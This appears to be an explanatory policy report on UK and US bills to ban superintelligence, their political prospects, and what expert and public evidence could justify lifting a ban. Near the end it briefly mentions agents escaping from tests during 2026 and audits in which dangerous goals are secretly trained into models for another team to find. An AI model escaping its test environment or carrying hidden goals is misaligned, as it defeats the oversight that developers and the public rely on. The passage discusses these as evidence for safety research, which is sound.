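Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, but that the government said it was not the right approach. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gives 13 November as the date for the bill's second reading, its first full debate, and explains that bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support. The bill had not become law by December.

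Burnham now shares more of the campaigners' worries but has not adopted their remedy. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that AI able to improve itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out his plan for an international agreement during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency, based on human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit. A Commons committee wants something between his plan and a ban. It proposed a regulator with the power to pause risky training and block a model's release, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

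The American bill goes further than Sobel's. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it in the Senate on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar introduced a version in the House the next day. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes its main parts:

- A permanent ban on AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.
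- Restrictions on systems that could help to create such AI.
- A pause on training, modifying or releasing advanced models until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has its staff and safety rules in place. The pause would cover models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law.
- Up to 20 years in prison for people who recklessly break certain rules.

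Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The objection has some force. Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research by August 2026, so a prosecutor could plausibly call it a system that might help create superintelligence. The bill's standard of "most fields" is also lower than the usual "virtually all".

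The British definition avoids counting fields, but regulators would need to know before a system was finished whether it could overpower the authorities. In practice both bills would therefore depend on their rules for earlier stages, such as limits on computing power, which inspectors can measure.

In early November, both versions of the American bill were still in committee. They will lapse if they haven't passed by the time a new Congress begins in January 2027, and TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders plans to reintroduce his then.

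He will have more allies. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, but that it is still unclear what their AI legislation will look like. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome opposition in the Senate. Trump has dismissed the need for guardrails, and Congress could override his veto only with two-thirds of both chambers. A permanent ban is therefore unlikely to become law before Trump leaves office, unless he or many Republicans change their minds.

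### What evidence would be enough

The Statement on Superintelligence doesn't specify who counts as a scientist or how many must agree. In a workable version, several hundred experts, none with shares in a developer, might judge a particular design against a risk limit set beforehand. If 95% of them put the risk below the limit and published their reasons, most people would call that a consensus.

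The experts would need evidence. Developers could try to correctly predict, for several generations in a row, how each new model would behave in unfamiliar situations. One team could also secretly train dangerous goals into some models and challenge another team to find them. Even if the second team found all 30 out of 30, its true miss rate could still be up to about one in ten at the 95% confidence level, so the exercise would have to be much larger. Developers would also need a long period without agents escaping from tests, and 2026 was a bad year for such escapes. All of this evidence would come from systems weaker than a superintelligence, so the experts would still have to argue that the results carry over.

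Public support is easier to measure, but majorities in many countries would have to last for several years in polls with neutral questions. People would also need to know the experts' estimate before answering.

Yudkowsky and Soares might not accept even a scientific consensus if it came from the present field, because they think today's researchers don't understand the problem well enough to know when they have solved it. They would presumably want a theory that explains why a system will keep its goals as it becomes more capable, as engineers can explain why a bridge will stand before anyone drives over it. Someone who thinks humans shouldn't hand over their affairs at all would remain opposed even with such a theory, but might be persuaded by other evidence, such as evidence of a threat to human survival that only superintelligence could stop.

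Bostrom's late pause would end when another year of work no longer reduced the risk enough to outweigh the lives lost to the delay. To apply that rule, a team would have to know the annual fall in risk to within about one percentage point. Published estimates of the danger range from Aaronson's 2% to Tegmark's 90%, so nobody can currently tell whether it fell last year.
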